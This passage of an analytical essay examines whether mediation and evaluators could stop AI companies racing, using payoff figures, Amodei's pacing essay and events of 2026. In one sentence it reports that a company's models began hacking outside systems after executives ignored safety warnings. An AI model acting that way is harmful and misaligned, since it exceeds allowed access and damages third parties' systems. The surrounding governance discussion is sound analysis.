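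With a threshold that low, a dispute like the one between Blake and Yael could determine whether a company races. If one company thought racing added 0.20 points to the risk and another thought it added 22.9, the first would race and the second would hold back. Mediation is therefore most promising among people who already fear a catastrophe but disagree about how likely it is. But eight weeks of argument in the Forecasting Research Institute's project hardly changed the participants' views.

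A signed promise to hold back does not change the table, because breaking it still raises a company's payoff from 50 to 72. Evaluators could change it by catching the cheat early, since the other company would then race as well and the cheat would end up with 40. With the original figures, cheating leaves a company worse off on average if evaluators catch it early more than about 69% of the time. Even then, a company that wrongly suspects its rival of racing will race too, since 40 is better than 18. A trusted source of information could prevent that mistake, so a mediator would have more to offer once the companies could reliably check each other's promises.

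Much of what happened in 2026 points to conflicting interests and unreliable promises. Amodei blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom, and recommends coordination partly because it would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. More agreement about the science would not have given developers those incentives. A company's public support for pacing is also weak evidence that it would hold back, because praising an essay doesn't commit it to anything. Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding on the day of the White House accord.

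Beliefs probably play some part. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives may have believed the warnings and gone ahead for commercial reasons. If they instead thought the warnings were wrong, a process that made them examine the evidence properly could have helped. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down in response to events, not through a moderated discussion.

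Competition between countries is even harder to manage. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, in part because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on exports to China. A hotline for correcting false alarms about incidents can't make either government trust the other to stop training a model. A foreign government is also much less likely than a domestic company to admit evaluators.

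One cause of racing resembles a dispute that ARCHES proposed to moderate. Amodei argues that a company can do more to pull others towards safer practices if it leads, but concedes that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this strategy induces competitors to race as well. Even developers who care more about safety than money can each conclude that they ought to be first because they believe they are the most careful, though at most one of them can be right. To settle the question through a trusted mediator, as in the ARCHES merger scenario, they would have to show it how they build and test their models, including the kind of evidence that Anthropic would not let METR publish.
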